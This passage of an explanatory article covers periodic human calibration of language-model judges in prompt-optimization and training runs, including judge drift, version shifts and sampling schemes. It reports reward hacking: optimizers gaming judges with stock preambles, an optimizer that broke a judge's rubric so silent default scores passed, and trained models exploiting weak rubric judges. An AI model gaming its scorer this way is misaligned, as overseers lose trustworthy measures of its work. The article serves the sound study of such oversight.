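# Periodic Human Calibration of Language-Model Judges During Optimization Runs

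## How a judge guides an optimization run, and why its agreement with people changes

Periodic human calibration is a way to supervise an automated process that revises prompts, texts or programs to raise their scores from a language model. At intervals, people rate a sample of its output, and the operator compares their ratings with the model's scores. If the ratings and scores no longer agree, the operator stops the process or corrects the scoring.

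An optimization run is an automated loop that repeatedly proposes new versions of something, called candidates, scores them, and keeps the best. The scorer is a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a person. A judge is cheap enough to score every output of every candidate and human raters are not, so the run relies almost entirely on the judge. If the judge's scores stop matching those people would give, the loop has no way to detect this, because the scores are its only record of progress.

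### One round of a run

Automatic prompt optimization shows the loop in a simple form. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, used it to improve the prompts with which four language models answered open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. A judge read each answer against a rubric and gave it a score between 0 and 1. One round went like this:

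1. Propose. The current prompt ran on 60 questions, with four answers to each. Answers that scored lower than they had under the original prompt went back to the model, which described what was wrong with them and wrote an edited prompt.
2. Score. The edited prompt, now a candidate, ran on 240 other questions, again with four answers to each. The judge scored all 960 answers.
3. Select. The candidate with the highest mean score became the current prompt, with the original prompt's score as a floor.
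4. Repeat, for six rounds in all.

No person takes part in any of these steps. Elganayni and colleagues reported gains of 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 on 2,541 further questions, but these are also gains in judge scores.

Other runs differ in how they judge and select prompts. The judge in *UPA* (2026), an automatic prompt search, compares two answers and returns one of five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a widely used prompt optimizer, tests each edited prompt on a small batch and scores it on the full validation set only if it beats its parent on that batch. It keeps a pool of prompts that do best on different questions and returns the one with the highest average at the end.

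A human check fits between selecting candidates and proposing new ones. People rate a sample of the current candidates' answers under the same criteria as the judge, and the operator compares their scores with the judge's. These ratings should not be used for selection, since the run would then start to fit them too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, built an audit of this kind for math problems, using an answer key that the judge never saw and that training never used. Human ratings serve the same purpose where no answer key exists.

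People can also contribute to an optimization run without checking the judge. In GEPA, human graders' written explanations of their ratings can go to the model that drafts the next edit, which helps that model propose edits but doesn't test the judge. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, part of a platform that the company planned to close on November 30, 2026, asked for at least one human annotation or one automatic grader result per example, so a user could run it with no human ratings.

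### Why one measurement before the run is not enough

A careful team measures a judge's agreement with people before using it. That figure covers only the outputs in the test set, and it may not measure the right property of them.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, which many teams would accept, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the judge's top-scored answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts get poor answers from every model. A judge can therefore look accurate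 by giving low scores to all the answers to those prompts, even if it can't pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, as selection requires.

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, found much the same in a loop as Landesberg did for a single selection. A model converted images of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times using a judge's feedback, while an exact metric hidden from the loop measured the true quality. When two outputs differed, the judge still gave them the same score in 37% to 49% of pairs. The loop did produce better versions, but no way of using the judge's scores reliably beat picking a version at random on both datasets.

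*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the stream of cases changes. The paper discusses judges of deployed chatbots, where users supply the new cases. In an optimization run, the process itself changes the cases, because each round's candidates descend from the ones the judge scored highest in the round before.

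A judge's agreement with the correct verdicts can change substantially when the mix of cases changes, even if the judge stays the same. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges accept more than 96% of valid outputs but catch fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the correct verdict 89% of the time on a test set where 90% of the outputs are valid, but 60.5% of the time on one where half are valid. Corrections fitted before the run can fail for a similar reason. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that methods which assume a "pass" always has the same probability of being right are sensitive to any shift between the calibration outputs and the outputs being scored.

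*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on prompt-optimization loops in commercial use, describes a judge tuned on a small set of code repositories. Its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time on that set and about 52% of the time on the full suite. Most of the full suite's reference scores came from a model tuned to imitate human raters, so the 52% figure only partly measures agreement with people.

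A judge's agreement with people can fall during a run because the run favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance, because candidates shift toward kinds that the judge systematically misjudges, or because the judge itself changes. Each cause calls for a different response, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Selecting on random error

Every judge score mixes the candidate's quality with some error, and keeping the highest score favors candidates that are good and candidates that got lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected split. In the simplest case, where the error averages zero:

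real gain = judged gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var(quality) is the variance of true quality among the candidates, Var(error) is the variance of the judge's error, and both gains are measured from the average candidate. The formula is exact if quality and error are independent and normally distributed. With equal variances, half of the judged gain is real, so a prompt that the judge scores 10 points above the average is, in expectation, 5 points above it. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, 80% of the gain is real.

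The share of a judged gain that is real tends to shrink as a run goes on, because early candidates may differ a great deal while later ones are often small rewrites of a single good prompt. If quality and judge error start with equal variances, and the standard deviation of quality then halves while the judge's error stays the same, the real share drops from one half to one fifth. The correlation between judge scores and quality, which under these assumptions is the square root of that share, drops from 0.71 to 0.45. An operator would see agreement fall even though the judge is as precise as it was in the first round.

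The formula measures a candidate's advantage over the average candidate, not over the prompt currently in use. Suppose the new candidates are on average 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the judge scores one of them 3 points above it. That candidate's judged advantage over its batch is 8 points. With equal variances, 4 of those points are real, so the candidate is 1 point worse than the current prompt.

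Such poor batches are common. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they started from. In their main experiment, loops that selected on 16 questions ended with selection scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Established optimizers also overestimated their gains. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries with 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores implied an improvement of 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

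Hu and Tang used exact right-or-wrong scoring, so the noise in their runs came mostly from the small number of questions. A judge's random errors would add to that noise. Their results suggest that noise more often keeps a run from improving than makes it worse. On the bank-query task, loops with 16 selection questions raised their selection scores by 12.5 points but finished 0.6 points below where they began, within the margin of error. Under the formula, a higher judged score within one batch still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues saw true quality begin to fall as optimization continued, and reasoned that well-behaved random error could not fully explain this.

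### Moving to where the judge is systematically wrong

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is the stage of a run when the judge's score keeps rising but human-rated quality stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn they measured to candidates leaving the range in which the scorer had learned to recognize quality. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a scorer may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then push answers past the length at which that holds. Judges may have many such shortcuts available. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple models given only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels, including human votes, in five public datasets. A judge could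 therefore agree quite well with people before a run by relying on surface features that stop tracking quality once the run optimizes for them.

In one of Wahi's loops, the optimizer began starting every explanation with a stock preamble full of vocabulary the judge rewarded. The judged pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. Averaging over more test cases would not have helped, because the error was in the same direction in each case.

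Zhou's experiment isolates the effect most cleanly, though Zhou trained a model instead of searching over prompts. A small model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. Zhou then had a frozen copy of the original judge score wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Since the judge was identical and the number of wrong answers barely changed, the wrong answers themselves must have become harder to catch. Similar gaps between pass rate and correctness appeared without training when Zhou had the judge pick the best of several answers.

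Adding more judges helped little. A panel of three judges from different model families, which passed an answer only if all three did, still accepted 55% of the later wrong answers. Elganayni and colleagues found a milder sign that gains can be specific to one judge. For all four models, prompts tuned against the stricter of their two judges gained less when the other judge scored them. Prompts tuned against the lenient judge showed no consistent loss of this kind. Neither comparison involved human raters, and two judges can make the same mistake.

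Zhou points out that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. On a factual task where the model was already right 89% of the time, no gap appeared. The risk of a gap is greatest in runs that begin with weak candidates on hard tasks.

### A change in the judge itself

Many judges are models that a company hosts and can alter. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that eight repetitions of an experiment in May 2026 showed a strong coupling between an evaluator and the agents adapting to it. Eight identical repetitions in June, through the same dated GPT-4o endpoint, showed none. The paper attributes the difference to a silent model update, though this is an inference by elimination from one case. An operator who relied on the endpoint's name would have had no warning that results might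 change.

Announced updates can be just as disruptive. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same set of machine-learning research proposals. One new version was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. Zhang and Yang distinguish a shift of the whole scale, which recalibration can repair, from a reordering of the items, which requires rescoring them, and from a loss of resolution, which makes the judge useless for that task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that five version updates changed severity by 19 to 133 points, in both directions, and that agreement with human graders clearly changed in four of the five.

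Updating the judge during a run makes scores from different rounds incomparable. The current prompt keeps its score from the old judge while the new judge scores its challengers, so if the new judge is more lenient, a challenger can win without being better. Rescoring the current prompt alongside each challenger avoids this error but does not restore the judge's agreement with people. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the statistical problem of distinguishing a change in the judge from a change in the candidates.

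### Four decisions

Catching these failures with human ratings requires deciding what to rate, how much, how often, and what to do when agreement drops, and each choice depends partly on the cause. Re-scoring a fixed set of old items will show that the judge has changed, but not that the run has started producing candidates the judge misjudges. People must rate current candidates to detect that. A few ratings may reveal a large drop in agreement but not a 3-point one. Checking every ten rounds is too infrequent to promptly catch a failure in the second round. Stopping the run makes sense if the cause is overoptimization, but after a provider updates the judge, going back to the old version, if it is still available, may be enough.

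Kleinkop and colleagues divide the upkeep of a deployed judge similarly into when to act, which method to use, which records to use it on, and how to rewrite the judge's prompt. Their experiments had a human reference score for every item, so they never had to decide how many ratings to buy. An operator who pays raters has to decide that too, and the other decisions have to fit within that budget.

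## Studies in which people rated the output of successive rounds

Having people rate the output of every round is the most direct way to learn whether a judge keeps agreeing with them during a run, but very few published experiments do this. In two experiments, people and judges scored successive versions of a text under the same written criteria. The judge's scores influenced the next version in only one of them, and neither optimized a prompt. Several other studies compare the judge with an answer key or a checking program at every round. They show how a judge can fail, but not whether people would give the same outputs lower ratings.

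### Essays edited on a judge's advice

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one copy of a language model edit college application essays on the advice of another copy. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

The experiment began with 23 essays by human writers. In each round the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 on four rubric items (conventions, depth, details and style), gave an overall score and wrote suggestions. Another copy of the model, the author, then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The judge and the author worked in a running conversation, and the researchers independently varied whether each saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model.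 Each rewrite replaced the previous version whatever its score, so inflated scores in this experiment can't come from selecting a candidate that happened to score high.

Separately from the runs, 23 paid raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the judge's rubric. Three raters scored each essay, so the 460 edited essays from each model needed 1,380 ratings. The researchers shuffled the essays and never gave a rater two from the same sequence, so raters could not compare a version with the one before it or credit it for following advice.

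With GPT-3.5, people and the judge gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the edited versions much higher than people did. In the last round, human scores fell while the judge's stayed the same. People and the judge agreed strongly only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other rubric items, human scores either stopped improving after the first edit or fell over the last few edits.

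Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without seeing the conversation or affecting later edits. These scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could evidently rate the essays roughly as people did, so the divergence came from the judge's role in the loop. Across the four settings, a clear gap between judge and people appeared only when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw more of the conversation than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues hypothesize that two copies of one model, reading the same history, come to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly credits.

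In one published sequence, the judge's feedback on an edited essay about leading a school choral group recommended deeper reflection on what the experience had meant. The writer changed a few words and added two closing sentences about trust and collaboration, and the judge's score for depth rose from 7 to 9. A judge that can see its own earlier advice may be rewarding the writer for taking it, which a person who reads only the finished essay cannot do. The writer then resubmitted the essay with no apparent change, and the score for details fell from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores was noise.

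With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but by less, and human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues took this as a hint that stronger models are less prone to the problem. Two models and 23 starting essays are a small sample, however, and the researchers never tried different models in the two roles. The result also applies only partly to prompt optimization, where the judge usually scores each answer in a fresh conversation. Keeping the run's history out of the judge's prompt removes the cause that this experiment identified, but not the others.

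### Farming advice scored by crop scientists

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice growers from data on 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan. In round 0 the model worked from one chart that ranked the factors behind a yield model's predictions. In each of ten further rounds it looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code for new analyses, and rewrote the advice using the results.

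Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 judges from five companies then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria: clarity, conciseness, specificity, practicality, relevance to local conditions, attention to costs, and scientific credibility. Each evaluator read the versions in a random order without knowing which round they came from. The average scores were:

| | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
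|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

Early rounds made the advice more specific. Round 0 recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while round 3 gave water depths in centimeters and the temperatures at which to act. Later rounds added investment returns, risk simulations and field classifications, and by round 10 the model had produced 93 figures. The crop scientists' score for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33.

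The judges scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the crop scientists did, but they put the rounds in much the same order. Rank correlations between the two groups ran from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility, where 1 would mean identical orderings. On all seven criteria and on the average score, the judges' best round was within one round of the crop scientists'. With only 11 rounds to rank, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the correlation on the average score runs from 0.09 to 0.94.

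Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the overscoring as a large constant shift, but their averages show that it grew from 1.1 points at round 0 to 2.5 at round 10. The judges' scores were useful for finding the peak but misleading about whether the whole run had been worthwhile. Between the first and last rounds, the judges' average rose by 0.4 points while the crop scientists' average fell by 1.0.

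Both groups also gave later rounds higher scores for attention to costs, although the data contained no prices or costs and the model had made up its economic reasoning. The crop scientists had a list of the variables in the data, but their scores may still have been correct under the criterion, which asked only whether the advice addressed costs, not whether it had any basis for doing so. People who rate under a flawed criterion will confirm the scores of a judge that follows the same criterion.

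Individual judges varied far more than the panel average suggests. The best, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the crop scientists' peak on seven of the eight score series (87.5%). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on one of the eight (12.5%). Picking one of the 11 rounds at random would land within one round of a peak in the middle of the run about 27% of the time.

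From these results Yamaguchi and colleagues derive a procedure for deciding when to stop:

1. Experts rate every round of one small pilot run.
2. Several candidate judges score the same rounds under the same written criteria.
3. The operator keeps the judges whose best round is within one round of the experts' on the criteria that matter, and drops any judge from the same model family as the writer.
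4. In later runs, the remaining judges rank the rounds, and the run stops once the best score so far no longer improves.
5. Experts review only the version that the judges selected.

A later run would need at most 12 readings, compared with 132 in the pilot (12 scientists each read 11 versions). But the paper presents the procedure as guidance from one case, not as a validated algorithm, and nobody has tried the screened judges on a second run. The 11 versions all came from a single run, and another run on the same data might have peaked elsewhere. Screening 14 judges on one run also risks the same selection error as choosing among candidates. The rule doesn't specify how many rounds without improvement should end a run. Because experts see only the final choice, they could reject a bad version but would not learn that an earlier one was better.

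A more basic limit is that these judges did not steer the run. Claude Sonnet 4 never saw their scores or comments, and each judge scored the advice in its own conversation, as the outside judge in the essay experiment did. The pilot therefore tests whether judges can follow changes in quality as a text drifts, but not whether they still agree with people after many rounds of optimizing for their approval. Using judges only to choose a stopping point selects mildly for high scores. The pilot does not cover runs in which the operator also passes the judges' criticisms to the writer.

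### Loops checked by programs and answer keys

A program can score every output of every round, which would be too much work for a panel of raters, but its standard may differ from what people want.

Kim's table-recognition loop had no human raters. Its reference was TEDS, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an output's tree structure and cell contents match the HTML supplied with the dataset. On 476 tables from financial reports, the mean score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over seven revisions, and 44% of that loss came at the first revision. On 272 tables from mixed documents, the mean barely changed, but 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

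Picking the best of the eight versions of each table would have raised the mean by 0.019 on the financial tables and 0.026 on the mixed ones. The judge used in the loop achieved 20% to 28% of that gain on the mixed tables, depending on how Kim broke ties. On the financial tables, its choices were worse on average than keeping the first version. Breaking ties in favor of the earliest version gave the best results, but that rule would help even if the scores carried no information, because quality tended to decline. Requiring a revision to beat the current version by a wide margin did not help. On the financial tables, margins of up to 40 points out of 100 still lowered the mean, and no revision met a margin of 60 or more.

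Some of this disagreement concerns convention. In one example, the judge flagged a section label in an ordinary first-column cell as an error that obscured the table's hierarchy. The model merged the row into a full-width header, which lowered the TEDS score because the reference HTML used the ordinary cell. A person reading the table might well prefer the merged header. Kim therefore limits the claims to the benchmark's objective, so the study cannot show how far the judge's assessments had moved from people's.

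The study also makes it harder to attribute a decline to the judge, because repeated rewriting alone caused one. When Kim removed the judge's comments from the loop and told the model only to improve its output, the loss on 99 tables was the same size. Telling the model to keep the existing structure unless the image clearly called for a change cut the share of severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%, but didn't raise average quality.

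In another loop, the judge's reports did make the answers worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers to instructions with explicit constraints, such as a required length or format, and a program counted how many constraints each answer met. The judge saw the answers but not the instructions. Over three rounds, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. When the judge could see the instructions, the share rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2. In a control, the model was asked to revise without receiving a report, and the share ended at 89.9%, so revision alone did not cause the drop.

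The damage came mainly from false alarms. In a single round on a larger set of 1,080 answers, revision without a report fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. Revision with the uninformed judge's reports fixed 90 and broke 331, of which the judge had wrongly flagged 185 as errors. Kumar and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, in which the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as happens when the constraints are in a separate system prompt. One round still lowered the share of constraints met by 8.0 percentage points. Uninformed reports also did harm when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the Gemini judge. Human raters therefore need to see the material the answer was supposed to respect. If they see only what the judge sees, they will probably miss the same errors.

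In a longer, five-round version of Zhou's self-training experiment, the gap between pass rate and accuracy persisted to the end. As a control, Zhou used the answer key to reward correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. The gap did not change, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

Zhou's results seem to conflict with the essay experiment, where scores from a judge outside the loop tracked people's ratings well. Judges not involved in Zhou's training still accepted more wrong answers after it than before. A 14-billion-parameter model, more than three times the size of the one in training, accepted 57% of wrong answers before and 77% after. The likely reason is that the inflation in Zhou's experiment came from the answers themselves. In the essay experiment it came from the conversation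 the judge had read, and it disappeared when the same model read the essay alone.

An operator can easily test for the first kind by having the judge rescore a late candidate in a fresh conversation. A large drop suggests that the run's history had inflated the score. If the score stays high, the candidate may be good or may have become better at passing, and telling these apart requires an independent reference such as human ratings.

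### Prompt optimization and other runs with few human ratings

No published prompt-optimization run appears to include human ratings at several points, and the usual practice is a single check at the end. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), a method for improving prompts without labeled answers, used one Llama 3.3 model both to guide the search and to score the final prompts. To test whether that model was favoring its own choices, the study had judges from other model families rescore the outputs of ten prompts from its method and ten from a rival. Its method stayed ahead under every judge. A small human study then compared the judge's ratings with people's on final outputs to which the judge had given different scores. A check like this can support or undermine the final result, but it can't show at which round agreement between the judge and people fell, or whether an earlier prompt was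 better.

Wahi's field report comes closest to such a study. It covers about fifty rounds of real prompt optimization across ten test suites, but it contains no round-by-round human ratings of the candidates. It also tracks a judge's agreement with mostly model-generated reference scores over six rounds, but in those rounds the loop was rewriting the judge's prompt while the rated code stayed the same. Exact agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% for the first five rounds and rose to 52% in the sixth.

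An early prototype in the same report shows that a fixed set of reference scores isn't enough protection, even when the loop optimizes for agreement with them. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without any scores. The surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for every missing score. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt. The failure was caught only when a person read what the judge had written.

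In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), six language models repeatedly refined their own translations, but the human raters checked only whether the models' feedback followed the required format, using 1,200 samples from the first and fifth rounds. For the three models whose fluency the study tracked, fluency and understandability kept rising while quality did not improve. Studies of reinforcement learning against rubrics tend to use a model rather than people as the reference. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the same outputs as the training judge every 20 steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained model wins under the rubric but loses when similar judges compare answers without the rubric.

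Judge-guided loops can improve a model's output. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, on its own scores. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, and training then favored the best over the worst. In comparisons by GPT-4, the model after one round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The model after a second round beat the first-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers' own blind ratings also favored the later versions.

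The human ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected are evidence against assuming that every run drifts, but they cover only two rounds, and the raters had a stake in the result. The loop also did not rely on its own scores alone, because another model, Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's judging improved as well, but they measured it on a fixed set of answers that people had written and ranked. A judge can improve on such a set and still misjudge the new answers that its own training produces.

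The loops that went wrong often did so early. The crop scientists' ratings peaked at round 3 of 10, and in the constraint experiment, 12.0 of the 16.8 points of damage from using the uninformed judge came in the first round. These loops rewrote the whole text each time, so the timing may not carry over to prompt searches that make small edits.

None of these studies tested periodic human calibration. The two that collected human ratings over multiple rounds used them only to analyze the run, not to stop it or correct the judge, so neither measured how much quality an intervention would have preserved. Both also compared average scores from round to round, which doesn't show whether the judge and the people agreed about individual outputs. In the study with crop scientists, the scientists and judges had only one version per round to score, so the study could not measure their agreement on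 competing candidates, which Landesberg found to be much weaker than overall agreement.

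## Choosing which candidates people rate

A run produces far more outputs than people can rate. In the Swiss law experiment, the judge scored 960 answers for each candidate prompt, while an operator might pay for 50 or 100 human ratings per check. Which outputs the operator picks determines which failures the check can find. A sample that estimates a round's average quality well may contain almost none of the outputs that the judge scores wrongly.

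### Sampling from the current round

The simplest rule gives every output in the current round an equal chance of selection. Without any adjustment, the average human rating in the sample then estimates the round's average quality, and the rate at which the judge and raters agree on the sample estimates their agreement rate across the round.

Uniform sampling is poor at finding rare failures. In the data Jain and colleagues used, only about 7.5% of outputs were invalid, so a uniform sample of 100 would include seven or eight on average. If a judge that had been catching a quarter of the invalid outputs stopped catching any, its overall agreement with people would drop by less than 2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 100.

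Uniform sampling also yields few direct comparisons between candidates. If five candidates each answer the same 240 questions, a uniform sample of 50 of the 1,200 answers will contain only about four pairs that answer the same question. Those pairs show whether the judge can choose between candidates. Landesberg recommends auditing a judge used for selection on how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. The operator can instead draw 25 questions at random and have people rate two candidates' answers to each. This makes the estimate of average quality less precise, because the ratings cover about half as many questions.

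Another option is to have people rate only what the judge scored highest, since that is what the run will keep. If they rate a random sample of the winning candidate's outputs, the average rating is a fair estimate of how people would rate that candidate. If they rate the highest-scored individual outputs, the judge will look too generous even when nothing has gone wrong, because selection favors outputs whose scores are too high by chance. Some gap between judge and raters is therefore normal here, and only a growing gap suggests a problem. Neither version includes the outputs and candidates the judge rejected, so neither can show whether the run is discarding good ones.

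Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and draws a random sample from each. Grouping by the judge's verdict gives raters enough rejected outputs to assess, even when the judge rejects very few. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a study of requirements that prompts leave unstated, checked its automatic evaluators this way. For each requirement, a person reviewed up to ten outputs the evaluator had passed and ten it had failed, and agreed with 95.6% of the verdicts overall.

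A figure like that describes a half-and-half mix of passes and fails, not the mix in the data. Suppose a judge passes 90% of outputs, and raters agree with 70% of its passes and 95% of its fails. The balanced sample will show agreement of 82.5%, but across all outputs it is 72.5%. To get the right figure, the operator weights each group's average by the group's share of the round:

overall average = sum over groups of (outputs in group / outputs in round) × (average rating in group)

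Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this estimate as a starting procedure, with answers grouped by judge score and ratings spread in proportion to group size. They also tested giving fewer ratings to groups where the judge seemed certain, which is sensible if certainty means that people would nearly all agree. On one question-answering system, this rule raised the mean squared error of the overall estimate by 72%. The top-scoring tenth of answers had almost perfect scores, so the rule cut that group from 25 ratings to 5, but people rejected 23% of those answers.

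Moving human ratings away from confident passes to save money would do more harm in an optimization run than in a fixed evaluation. Optimization pushes candidates toward high scores, so more outputs will score near the top as the run proceeds, and false passes also accumulate there. The operator will then have the least human evidence about the kind of output that the run increasingly produces.

Grouping by topic can reveal a failure that a pooled sample misses. Li's *Who Drifted* simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic and one criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when it sent 30% of items to the reference scorer, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it while sending the same shares of items. The reference scorer was a stronger model, not people. Grouping also leaves fewer ratings for each topic, and it helps only if the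 failure follows the topics that the operator chose. It would not help detect a stock preamble that fools the judge in every topic.

### Rating what the judge has just begun to credit

A run changes its outputs to raise their scores, so the outputs whose scores have just risen are the most direct evidence of what it has learned. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used this idea to follow Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it was trained to answer medical or science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a judge produced the reward by marking each criterion as met or not met. The researchers ran the experiment with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and again with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

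Every 25 training steps, the model answered a fixed set of 300 test questions in its field. The judge marked the answers, and so did a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies. The researchers then computed an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate at checkpoint t = Σ w·N(t)·J(t) / Σ w·N(t)

The sums run over every criterion of every question, and w is the criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three panel models mark the criterion as not met. The rate is the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel rejects.

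With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models two and four times the size showed much the same rise in medicine, so the problem was not limited to small models.

Rating new passes separately can reveal false progress that a random sample would mostly miss. Suppose the judge accepts 200 outputs in a round, 180 of which it also accepted in the previous round. If people would reject 10% of the old passes and 60% of the new ones, false passes make up 15% of everything accepted, which looks like a mild problem. A random sample of 30 passes would include only about three new ones. Rating all 20 new passes instead would take fewer ratings and show that most of the apparent progress was false.

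The exploitation rate is hard to interpret, however, because random judge errors also produce new credits. Suppose a model's answers meet 400 of 1,000 criteria, and the judge credits 95% of the met criteria and 10% of the unmet ones, at random each time. If the next version of the model meets 100 more criteria, about 30% of the judge's new credits will be wrong. If the version after that makes no progress, about 65% will be wrong. The rate rises only because the model stopped improving, since there are 45 wrong new credits both times and the judge is no easier to fool.

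An operator should therefore compare the rate with its value early in the run and look for independent evidence of a decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found such evidence on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain to the end. Random errors in crediting could explain a plateau, but not such a fall. A language model also graded these HealthBench answers, although it was not part of the training or the panel.

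The study also tested a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then computed the log-probability the model gave each answer with and without the rubric. The gap between the two, averaged per token, approaches zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. In medical runs with the weak judge at three model sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best.

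The signal requires access to the model's probabilities, and the study tested it only on training. It may not carry over to prompt search, where a prompt that copied in the rubric would close the gap without improving the answers.

No person rated any output of these runs, but the researchers compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. On macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, the panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong training judge both scored about 80 out of 100. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as a lower bound on what people would find, because the rates count only unanimous rejections. But the panel agrees with experts no better than the strong judge does, so it can also reject answers that experts would accept. The experts rated answers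 from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so this comparison doesn't test whether the panel stayed accurate on what the trained models wrote later.

In periodic calibration, people would take the panel's place. The operator keeps the same test questions in every round, lists the outputs or criteria that the judge has accepted since the last check, and sends a random sample of them to the raters. This sample misses three kinds of error: outputs that the judge wrongly accepted from the start, good outputs that it has begun to reject, and outputs that get worse while their scores stay the same. The raters therefore also need to rate a sample from the rest of the round.

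### Getting back to an overall figure

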